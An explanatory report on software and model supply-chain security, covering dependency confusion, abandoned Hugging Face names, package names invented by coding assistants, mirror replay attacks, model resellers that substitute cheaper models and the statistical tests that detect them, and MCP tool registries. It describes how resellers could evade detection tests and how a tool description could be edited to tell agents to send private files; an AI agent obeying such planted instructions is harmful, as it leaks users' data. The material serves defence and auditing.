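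The impostor package contained a program that collected the machine's name, its environment variables (where many developers keep passwords), the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out through encrypted DNS queries. The program ran only when code imported the triton library, which PyTorch did not do by default, so not everyone who installed the package lost data. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, though outsiders cannot verify the deletion.

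PyTorch said the attack worked because PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. According to pip's documentation, however, pip chooses the highest version number across all indexes, so the fake package presumably had the higher one. PyTorch renamed the dependency from torchtriton to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to hold the new name. If it had reserved the original name earlier, it would have prevented the attack with almost no effort. A lock file would have helped only some users, because people who install nightly builds want a new version every day and keep updating the file.

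### Abandoned model names

Model names on Hugging Face can pass to strangers, as GitHub names can. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed the consequences in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

A model's name can become available in two ways. If the owner deletes the account, requests for the model fail and users notice. If the owner transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new name. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update the name in the code. When an attacker later registers the old account's name and creates a model with the same name as the original, the redirection ends and those programs download the attacker's model.

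Saraf and Balassiano looked for such names in catalogues whose models customers would expect to have been vetted. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue in a few steps, and both listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name from each catalogue, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own server, and deployed it. Both times they gained control of the machine that served the model. On Google's service, that machine was an isolated container with limited access to anything else. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which gave them an initial foothold in the customer's cloud account.

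Vertex AI showed a green tick beside each model that Google had verified could run on the platform. The tick did not mean that the account still belonged to the model's creator. The catalogues listed approved models by name and fetched the files later.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim. Kaggle offered several such models as well. These figures measure exposure, and the report describes no criminal use of the method.

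Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The scan may miss a model if an attacker claims the author's name first, because the name then has an owner again. Saraf and Balassiano recommend two defences that do not depend on how quickly a provider acts. A user can specify the model's exact commit as well as its name. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents, so the attacker's copy has a different identifier and the download fails. Alternatively, a company can scan the model, copy it to its own storage and never fetch it by name again.

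### Package names that coding assistants invent

An attacker can also register a name that never belonged to anyone. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and if many users receive the same invented name, those who try to install it will get whatever the attacker has published under it. This practice is called slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) analyzed 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 language models. The share of recommended packages that did not exist averaged at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker can find names worth registering by asking a model the questions that developers ask.

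In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested whether people install such packages. He registered huggingface-cli, a name that models often invented for Hugging Face's command-line tool, and uploaded an empty package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A research project at Alibaba had copied the invented command into its installation instructions.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably too high for current assistants, many of which can look up a package before recommending it. But a lookup stops helping once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. Kalu and Davis suggest that AI agents could check signatures before adding a component. That works against packages that impersonate real projects, but an invented name has no real publisher, so the agent has no identity to check the attacker's valid signature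 against.

An approved list does stop this attack, because nobody has approved the invented package. A caching proxy fetches it like any other.

### The official case for private registries, and their limits

US government guidance favours private registries. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022) lists setting up repositories of vetted open-source components as an example of good practice. The Department of Defense runs one for container images, called Iron Bank. For AI systems, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by the NSA and partner agencies in April 2024, advises organisations to keep models and code in version-controlled storage with access controls, and to check each artifact's origin and integrity with signatures and checksums. These documents contain expert recommendations and don't measure how many attacks a private registry prevents.

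The practical argument for a private registry is strongest after an attack. When a release is reported to be malicious, a company whose machines all install from its registry can block the release there and search one log to see who installed it. Without a registry, it has to examine every laptop and build server.

The same server can also keep the malware in circulation. If PyPI deletes a malicious release, a proxy that already has a copy may go on serving it until an administrator removes it. Astral's documentation shows that PyPI's responses allow installers and proxies to cache package files for 365,000,000 seconds, more than eleven years, which is reasonable because a published file should never change. Individual machines keep copies too, which is why PyTorch told users to clear pip's cache as well as uninstall torchtriton.

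Approved lists delay good releases along with bad ones. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, soon after it became public. If a company's reviewers take two weeks to approve a fixed version, the company stays exposed to such attacks for those two weeks. uv's default behavior can have a similar effect. If the company's registry holds an old copy of a public package, uv doesn't check PyPI, so it never offers the fixed version there. Companies could skip review for releases labelled as security fixes, but attackers can use that label for malicious releases too.

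A cooldown delays new releases by a fixed time instead of waiting for a reviewer. uv can apply one to a single registry, for example by refusing files less than seven days old from PyPI while accepting the company's own files immediately. The cooldown relies on each file's upload time, which some private registries do not provide. Astral's documentation describes a setting that turns the cooldown off for those registries.

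Staff accounts are another risk, because uv prefers the company's registry for every package name, not just internal ones. An employee who can upload there, or an intruder with that employee's password, could add a package called numpy, and every machine in the company would install it instead of the real numerical library. Marking the registry as "explicit" in uv prevents this, because uv then takes from it only the packages a project assigns to it.

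The registry software may itself have flaws. In August 2024 JFrog disclosed a flaw in its widely used registry product, Artifactory, that could let an attacker poison the cache so that the server would deliver a harmful file as a genuine one. Public registries have had similar trouble. Kalu and Davis note that an intruder broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for Ruby packages, in 2013, and that in 2016 its operators found a bug that could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages.

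### Old packages with valid signatures

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) found in *A Look In the Mirror* that signatures on packages are not enough to protect users from an attacker who controls a mirror. Linux distributions rely on volunteers to run mirrors of their packages, and the researchers wanted to know how hard it would be for a criminal to run one. They invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator, Jeremy Martin. They then rented a server for $200 a month and applied to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five accepted the server as an official mirror. Military and government computers were among those that downloaded packages from it.

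The researchers served only correct files, but they worked out what a hostile mirror could have done. Without the distribution's signing key, a mirror can't sign malware, but it can keep old packages that have known security holes and valid signatures. In a replay attack, it gives these to someone installing a package for the first time. In a freeze attack, it keeps serving the same list of packages, so users never learn of updates. *Attacks on Package Managers*, a web page by the same team, gives the example of a flawed version of OpenSSL, the encryption library, in Debian. The list that included this version still had a valid signature, so a mirror could use it to keep a computer on that version.

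The damage this could do depended on what the distribution signed. The researchers recorded 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and estimated how many computers an attacker could have taken over with 25 exploitable old versions.

| What the distribution signs | What a hostile mirror can serve | Computers compromised in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the packages | Its own malware, or an extra package with a known hole | More than 3,000 |
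| Each package's description separately | Any mixture of old versions | About 900 |
| One list that covers the whole collection | Old versions that were all current on the same date | Under 500 |
| The same list, with checks on its age | Only current packages | None |

In these simulations, the researchers chose the exploitable versions at random. A real attacker would look for holes in popular packages and do better. But most installers refuse to replace a package with an older version, and the researchers could not tell from the mirror's records which requests were first installations. The middle two figures are therefore upper limits for the requests they recorded.

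The Update Framework (TUF), which also distributes Sigstore's keys, grew out of this work. It divides the signing among four roles, which TUF's specification defines. The root role names the keys for the others. The targets role signs the hash and size of every file. The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all those descriptions, so that a mirror can't mix files from different dates. The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot. A client accepts new metadata only if three conditions hold:

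valid signatures ≥ required number

version ≥ last version seen

current time < expiry time

The second condition stops a mirror from taking a client back to an older list. The third limits how long a freeze can last. If the timestamp expires after a day, a mirror can hide Tuesday's security fix only until Monday's timestamp expires, and then the client reports a problem. TUF cannot make a hostile mirror deliver the fix, but according to TUF's *Security*, a client under attack should at least recognise that it could be missing something.

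The timestamp key has to sit on a connected server because it signs so often. TUF's designers accept this because a thief who has only that key can't approve new files. The keys for the root role stay offline.

PyPI has been slow to adopt the design. Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues proposed it in *PEP 458* (2013), and the Python community accepted the plan, but it had not reached production by July 2024, according to EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024). One obstacle is the size of the metadata. In *Mercury*, Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) calculated that with existing methods each user of a large, fast-changing registry would have to download metadata two to three times the size of an average package, and they designed a method that uses less bandwidth.

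Every caching proxy and offline mirror in a company is in the same position as the mirror that Cappos and colleagues set up. Offline mirrors also conflict with expiry times. A computer on an isolated network cannot distinguish a disk that arrives two months late from a freeze attack. The organisation must either import fresh metadata on a strict schedule or configure its clients to accept expired metadata.

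### Whether signatures must travel with packages

Kalu and Davis argue that a signature stays with a package that passes through a proxy or mirror, while the registry's controls do not. They rate the need for a signature by the number of parties a user has to trust. When a publisher gives software directly to a user, there are two parties, and a signature is optional. A registry brings the number to three, and the need ranges from optional to important. A proxy, mirror or disk brings it to at least four, and a signature is important.

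The opposing view is that the money would be better spent on securing a few central registries, with checksums to detect changes in transit. This is a strong argument because signing requires work from every publisher and user, while a registry can improve security for millions of people at once. Lock files strengthen it because the hashes they record can also be checked elsewhere. If a developer creates a lock file while connected directly to PyPI, its hashes will reveal any later change by a proxy or on a disk, without a signature.

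That protection ends at the next update. A new version has a new hash, and if the developer gets both through the proxy, an intruder who controls the proxy can supply both. The publisher's recorded identity remains useful because the same publisher should sign the new version. A hash from a trustworthy source is therefore enough for packages that a company has already locked, but Kalu and Davis have the better argument about new versions that arrive through a proxy.

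Part of the dispute is over what counts as signing. Kalu and Davis include a checksum if the publisher distributes it through its own authenticated channel, and object only to relying on the registry's checksum. Their claim that signing counters dependency confusion holds only if the installer already expects Example Models as the signer, because the owner of the fake exm-tokens 99.0 can sign that package too. A signature alone does not prevent replay, since the old packages in the 2008 study were all properly signed.

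Whether a private registry copies a component's signature depends on where the signature is stored. RPM, the package format of Fedora and CentOS, can store a signature inside the package, so any copy of a signed package includes it. An OMS signature is a file in the model's folder, so it is kept when the whole folder is copied. PyPI keeps attestations in separate documents and links to them from its index, so a proxy that writes its own index and copies only the packages omits them. Cosign also stores container signatures as separate objects in the registry, and a tool that copies only the image does not include them.

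Support for attestations differs between products, versions and package formats, so administrators need to test their own registry. They can pick a package that has an attestation on PyPI, request it through the private registry and see whether the attestation is still available. If it isn't, the registry can verify attestations as packages enter and sign a list of the packages it accepted. Machines inside the company then need only one key, as Debian's users do. Anyone who controls that key can vouch for any package, so the company has to guard it as carefully as a public registry would.

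## Remote services: certificates and tests of which model answers

A company can keep its own copy of a package or an open model, but the customer of a remote service has no file to hash or signature to check. The customer's program does check the server's certificate each time it connects.

### What a server certificate establishes

Suppose a program calls a model service at api.example-models.com. The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses.

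1. The program and the server agree on a fresh encryption key.
2. The server sends its certificate, which contains its domain name and public key.
3. The program checks the certificate's chain and dates, as in code signing, and compares the name with the address it called.
4. The server signs a record of the exchange with its secret key. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the key can make this signature.

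To get an ordinary certificate, the operator only has to show that it controls the domain, for example by publishing a value chosen by the certificate authority. The program can therefore verify that its encrypted connection leads to whoever controls api.example-models.com. In mutual authentication, the program presents a certificate too, so the server can also identify the customer.

Like Sigstore, these certificate authorities record certificates in public logs. Encryption Consulting explains that the logs help people detect and revoke certificates issued to the wrong applicant. The major browsers reject a certificate without a log's receipt. Most programs that call model services don't check for a receipt, so they depend on the domain's owner to watch the logs.

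The maximum lifetime of certificates for websites and services is also being cut, from 398 days to 47, under a schedule the CA/Browser Forum (2025) adopted in April 2025. The limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026, and Hicks lists the next limits as 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stays one day below each maximum. The limit for each certificate depends on its date of issue, as Helme's table shows, so some 398-day certificates can remain in use until April 2027.

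The same ballot reduces how long a certificate authority may rely on an earlier domain check from 398 days to 10. This matters when a domain changes owners, because the former owner may still hold a valid certificate for it. Short certificate lifetimes also protect against stolen keys better here than in code signing. A server has to sign every new connection, so a stolen key becomes useless once its certificate expires, whereas in code signing a timestamp can keep a thief's signature valid after that date.

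### A reseller with a valid certificate

Suppose a reseller offers GPT-6 Astra at half the official price. A developer switches a program to the reseller's address and access key, and the program works as before. The reseller's certificate is genuine, but it covers only the reseller's domain.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that TLS encrypts each connection separately. The reseller decrypts the developer's request and opens a second connection to a model of its choice. It can forward the request to Astra, send it to a cheaper model or a quantized copy of an open model, add hidden instructions, or edit the answer. The reply includes the model's name, but the reseller fills in that field.

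Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models, which gave at most their family name and developer. The models answered questions about their size or precision reliably less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction telling the model that it was LLaMA, made by Meta, usually changed even the family name it gave.

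Many people rely on such services. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services in the code of 187 research papers. If a service substituted another model for the one named in a paper, the paper attributes its results to the wrong model.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Researchers test a service by comparing its answers with those of a reference, either the official service or a copy of the model that they run themselves. A language model's output is partly random, so two identical copies can give different answers to the same prompt, and the comparison has to be statistical.

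Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set the pattern in *Model Equality Testing*. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of one) and computes:

D = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

Suppose these averages are 12, 14 and 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6, whereas two copies of the same model should give a value near 0. To see whether 6 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them into two groups at random and recompute D, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a D of 6 or more, the test flags the service.

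With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In summer 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 Llama services from nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. The test doesn't show whether a difference comes from quantization, a faulty setting or a different model.

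Cai and colleagues then showed how a provider could evade the test. When a simulated provider answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test rarely detected a complete switch to the 8-bit copy. Text classifiers, which can usually tell different models apart, did no better than chance at separating quantized models from the originals.

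Token probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, reveal more about which model answered than the finished text does. But many services don't provide them, and customers can't compare them without the original weights.

Two newer tests use questions chosen to separate models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask for simple choices, such as a number or a colour, because each model has its own favourites. They store 1,000 reference answers to each of five questions, then ask the suspect service each question 50 times. For each question they compare the counts:

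χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the reference model returns the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers and the service returns it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, the best estimate of how often it returns 7 would be 720/1,050, or 69%, so we would expect about 34 of the service's 50 answers to be 7. The χ² statistic over all four counts is 19.9, and a value that large would occur less than once in 100,000 tests if the models were the same.

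The method turns each χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance, and combines the five:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives great weight to one very small p-value. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0005, so one revealing question is enough to detect a substitution. The researchers tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. They tested four of the advertised models with different numbers of requests, and 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

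The test often raised false alarms when the researchers changed an honest service's instructions or settings. With DeepSeek's model, requests for lowercase answers or a particular answer format triggered a false alarm at least 99% of the time. A reseller that adds a harmless instruction could therefore fail the test even though it serves the advertised model.

*KBF*, by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), is less sensitive to such changes. It asks for obscure numerical facts to which the reference model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Other models are unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. The tester first measures how often the reference contradicts its own stored answers and takes a cautious upper limit, p₀. If the service disagrees on k of n questions, the test computes:

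p = probability of at least k disagreements in n questions, if each has probability p₀

With p₀ at 15%, an honest service would disagree on about 30 of 200 questions, and 50 disagreements would be very strong evidence of a difference. The method caught all 155 substitutions that could save a reseller money or trouble. It raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials or in another 30 with changed settings. Even if all 46 trials were independent, these results would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6%. In simulations where a service substituted another model for as few as 15% of requests, the method detected it 95% of the time.

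These tests fail if a reseller recognises the questions and sends them to the real model. New questions that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise. A reseller could also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint. Wu and colleagues note that other researchers have already done this.

### What testers found at real resellers

Zhang and colleagues tested three unofficial services that each sold eight models. They used LLMmap, a program that matches a model's replies against a database. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. On the real services, 11 of the 24 models failed the test. One service sold GPT-4o-mini for 9% more than the official price, but its replies matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

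The 11 were not necessarily all cheap substitutes, because in four cases the replies matched a newer or larger model than the advertised one. Two services' "GPT-5" matched a nine-billion-parameter model but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly do so well, so LLMmap probably detected a real difference but named the wrong substitute.

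A model can also pass the identity test but perform badly. Gemini-2.5-flash passed on all three services, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% when accessed through Google. The researchers suspect that the services had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 models on six platforms. Wu and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026 on 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 questions five times each and compared the share of correct answers with the official service's. To find out how much substitution the test could detect, they simulated services by mixing real answers from official and cheaper models. The table gives the share of these simulated services that the test flagged.

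| Advertised model and substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

These rates are optimistic because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models. Even so, a reseller that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, would almost always have passed.

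The test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that low prices are a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but they compared only three services.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 reseller-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven pairs gained or lost a flag. The researchers did not measure how often the flag would change for an unchanged service. A customer relying on such a test should run it repeatedly.

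Some problems were unrelated to the model's identity. Four resellers returned requests to use tools even though the customer had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and account balances at one showed that it charged for the extra tokens. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software installation, but a reseller could have made such additions only for customers whose agents run commands automatically.

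### Hardware attestation

Unlike statistical tests, which look for a difference in behaviour, hardware attestation aims to prove which program and weights are running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor's memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Cai and colleagues describe a model service built this way.

1. The processor hashes the software that starts inside the protected area. That software checks the disk, and the model server checks the hash of the weights before loading them.
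2. The server creates a key pair in protected memory, for its encrypted connections.
3. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash and identifying the server's public key. The key for this signature comes from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software's hash with the expected one, which anyone can work out if the source code is public.
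5. The client checks that its connection uses the public key in the report. If it skips this, a reseller can show a genuine report from someone else's machine.

For an open model, the client can also compare the hash of the weights with the publisher's hash. Nobody outside the company knows the correct hash of a proprietary model, so attestation can show only that the name has always referred to the same weights. This would expose a silent replacement, but not a description that was false from the start.

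The slowdown from protection appears modest. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced its output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, the reduction was 15%.

The client must still trust the chip makers and whoever has examined the server's source code. It must also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. On AMD processors they recovered secret keys from software running in the protected area, but not the attestation key. A dishonest provider has the physical access that this attack requires. Intel's reports also use P-256, one of the curves now under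 suspicion.

Microsoft's Azure has rented out protected virtual machines with H100 processors since 2024, and start-ups such as Tinfoil have since begun to sell attested access to open models. This helps customers of an ordinary reseller only if the encrypted connection runs all the way to the protected program. Wu and colleagues mention designs that put the reseller's forwarding software in a protected area, and signed responses, in which the original provider signs details of how it produced an answer. A reseller could not forge a signed response, but customers would have to trust what the provider says about its own model. Both approaches need the cooperation of a provider or reseller, while statistical tests do not.

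### Publisher names in directories of agent tools

AI agents call remote tools as well as remote models. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer tools such as a weather lookup or a database search. MCP's documentation describes the official MCP Registry as a central directory of public tool servers, still in preview and backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft.

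A publisher's login determines which names it may use. According to Model Context Protocol, someone who logs in to GitHub as alice can publish io.github.alice/weather-server, and a company that controls example.com can use names beginning with com.example. The registry's code page on pkg.go.dev lists four ways to prove control: a GitHub login, a GitHub Actions workflow, a DNS record or a check of the company's website. These checks stop a stranger from using the company's name, but not from registering a similar domain.

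The registry holds descriptions of servers, and the software itself is hosted on sites such as npm. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, includes a check that the publisher owns the package it lists. For example, an npm package must contain the server's registry name, so a publisher can't present someone else's package as their own.

Remote servers get a weaker check. The registry confirms that alice controls her name but, according to Model Context Protocol, does not confirm that she controls the address she lists. An agent that connects to the address checks its TLS certificate, which proves control of the domain, but neither check links that domain to alice.

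The operator can also change what a tool does after the registry has listed it. Agents read a tool's description to decide how to use it, so an operator could add an instruction to send private files with each request. A company can record the descriptions it has approved and block a tool when its description changes. This doesn't help if the operator changes only the tool's code.

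## Measurements and interviews: how much is signed and who checks

Researchers have counted signatures in public registries for about ten years. They know much less about how many users check those signatures, because registries can record downloads but not what people do with the files afterwards.

### Signing before 2024

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared registries that treated signing differently. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required PGP signatures since 2005. PyPI accepted PGP signatures but stopped encouraging them in 2018. Docker Hub offered a signing tool built into Docker's commands. Hugging Face let publishers sign individual changes to a model and took no position on whether they should.

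The researchers chose packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023 and tried to verify every signature, except on Maven Central, where they took a random sample. The table gives their results for 2023, and its last column combines the two before it.

| Registry | Artifacts examined | Signed | Signatures that passed | Validly signed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 1.55 million files | 97.1% | 72.9% | about 7,080 |
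| Docker Hub | 5 million image versions | 1.0% | 100% | 100 |
| PyPI | 2.75 million files | 0.2% | 48.4% | about 10 |
| Hugging Face | 2.02 million changes | 0.1% | 23.9% | 1.5 |

On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the failures in 2023 involved the public key. On Maven Central the key had usually expired, while on PyPI it was most often missing from the public key servers or revoked by its owner. The researchers counted keys as expired based on the date they checked them, so some of these signatures were valid when the publisher made them. But 16.8% of the Maven files with expired keys had been signed after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

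Docker Hub's perfect score is partly due to its tool, which doesn't let publishers upload a bad signature. The researchers couldn't find out why signatures failed on Hugging Face, because the site doesn't publish its users' keys and its engineers declined to share them.

The comparison suggests that requiring signatures increases their number and that good tools improve their quality. Docker's tool prevented mistakes, but hardly anyone used it. Smaller policy changes also seem to matter. Signing on PyPI declined after the site removed signatures from its web pages in March 2018, and signing on Docker Hub rose a few months after the site began showing more information about each image in September 2019. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders put a backdoor into a widely used network-management product, had no visible effect on any of the registries, and neither did the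 US government orders that followed.

The evidence on these smaller changes is weak. The researchers compared signing rates before and after each event, but the same test also found a significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, and Docker's publishers had no reason to react to that decision. The evidence for the effect of a requirement is much more convincing because the gap between 97% and 1% is so large.

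Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that outside Maven Central, once a package had one signed release, its later releases were about 40 times as likely as average to be signed. They conclude that getting started is the hard part. But the same pattern would appear if a few careful maintainers signed everything and the rest never considered signing.

PyPI dropped PGP after William Woodruff, later a co-author of PEP 740, audited its signatures in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that over three years, maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major key servers. Nearly half of the others were useless, for example because they had expired or did not identify their owner, which left 36% of the keys. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files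 uploaded in that time. Four days after the audit, PyPI announced that it would ignore any new PGP signatures.

### Adoption in 2026

PyPI's new attestations spread faster because most maintainers who adopted them did so without taking any action. From 29 October 2024, the standard GitHub tool for publishing to PyPI automatically created an attestation for any project that used trusted publishing, which covered about 20,000 packages, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations*. At first, 18 of the 360 most-downloaded packages had an attestation. That was about 15% of those that could have had one, because about two-thirds of the 360 had not published anything since the feature began.

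In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads included an attestation. Maintainers published more than 20% of all files through trusted publishing, and over 50,000 projects were using it.

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how common attestations are. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues) found them on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry (npm, PyPI, RubyGems or Rust's crates.io). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Igor Santos-Grueiro) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

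The two studies counted different packages. Solarin and colleagues listed every package in each registry and looked at its latest release. Many of those releases predate the availability of attestations, so they can't have them. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and counted a package as having provenance if any of its releases carried it. In one of his samples, about half of the popular candidates had enough releases to qualify, but only 13.7% of the random ones did.

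A rough calculation shows that this difference is large enough to explain the gap. If 13.7% of packages release regularly, 25.9% of those have provenance, and no others do, then the share of all packages with provenance is:

0.137 × 0.259 = 0.035, or 3.5%

This falls within the range that Solarin and colleagues found. (The 13.7% covers five registries together, so the result is only approximate.)

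The higher figures are more relevant to a team deciding whether to require attestations, because most projects depend mainly on packages that still receive updates. Even so, refusing every package without an attestation would block about half of the popular ones.

Santos-Grueiro's recent PyPI samples, taken together, show attestations on 58 of 120 popular packages (48%) and 30 of 117 random ones (26%). He drew the popular packages from the 300 most downloaded. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% that Trail of Bits found in 2024, which included packages with no recent release. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, a web page that tracks the top 360 packages, now separates those without attestations into three groups: those last updated before attestations existed, those whose source code is on a site that can't produce them, and those that could have them but don't.

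Signing is rarer on other registries. Santos-Grueiro found keyless signatures on 5.9% of the RubyGems releases in his samples and 0.1% of those on Maven Central. On crates.io, 13% of packages had a record of the workflow that uploaded them, but this record is not a signed attestation, so users have to trust the registry that it is accurate.

Most projects that start publishing attestations keep doing so. Of 188 packages that had published at least one stable release with an attestation, 19 later published a stable release without one.

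### Rebuilding 34,005 packages

Solarin and colleagues also tested how often an outsider can rebuild a package from its source code and get a match, using the latest release of 34,005 packages as of May 2026. To study the effect of provenance, they deliberately included 16,005 packages, nearly half the sample, that had an attestation or a trusted-publishing record. They left out packages with no link to public source code, which made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of each registry.

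Their program handles each package in four steps.

1. It looks for the exact version of the source code. If the package has provenance, the program takes the commit from there. Otherwise it looks for a commit recorded inside the package, then for a tag that matches the version number, then for a commit from around the upload date that mentions the version. If all else fails, it takes the last commit before the upload.
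2. It works out which build tools the project used and installs them. It also sets the build's timestamp to match the original, because many tools write the date into their output.
3. It builds the package with the registry's standard command. It doesn't run the project's own workflow, since an attacker might have tampered with that.
4. It compares the new package with the published one and records the strictest level that they meet.

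| Level | What has to match |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every byte |
| 2 | The contents of every file; timestamps, file order and compression may differ |
| 3 | All the code; documentation and certain descriptive files may differ |
| 4 | What the program does, even if the code differs |

The researchers did not test for level 4, because no method can reliably show that two different programs behave the same way. They counted a package as verified if it reached any of the first three levels. They also built each package twice, and the two builds were identical for at least 93% of the packages in each registry. Random variation in the build therefore explains few of the mismatches with published packages.

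The next table covers packages without provenance. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds verified | Verified, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The range usually quoted from this study, 52.9% to 87.4%, excludes packages the program could not build at all. Those builds failed most often because the program couldn't find the right source code. Rust packages did best because the standard Rust tool records the commit inside the package.

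Packages with provenance did much better. On npm, the program verified about 53% of them, twice the share for packages without provenance. To find out whether the attestations were responsible, the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the recorded commit, searching for it as they had for the other packages. This let them divide the advantage into two parts, given here in percentage points.

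| Registry | Advantage without using the recorded provenance | Added by using it |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 39.9 | 3.6 |
| npm | 24.5 | 1.5 |
| crates.io | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| RubyGems | 16.5 | −0.9 |

Almost all of the advantage therefore comes from how these projects are run. A project that publishes attestations probably also tags its releases properly and builds them in a standard way, which makes the right source code easy to find even without the attestation.

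Recorded provenance can point someone rebuilding a package to the wrong commit. Some workflows start from one commit, change the version number, commit that change and publish the package from the new commit. The provenance still lists the commit that started the workflow.

To find out what else went wrong, the researchers examined 134 packages that had provenance but whose rebuilds did not match the published versions byte for byte. They used an AI coding agent to propose a cause for each difference, correct it and rebuild the package to see whether the match improved. Of the 185 causes they identified, 61% were different versions of the build tools, changes that the workflow had made to the source code, or extra files that the workflow had generated. For example, the publisher of the Python package tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. The project's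 files did not specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which produced different C code.

Running the project's own workflow on another machine hardly helped. The researchers tried this with 210 packages and got a better result for five.

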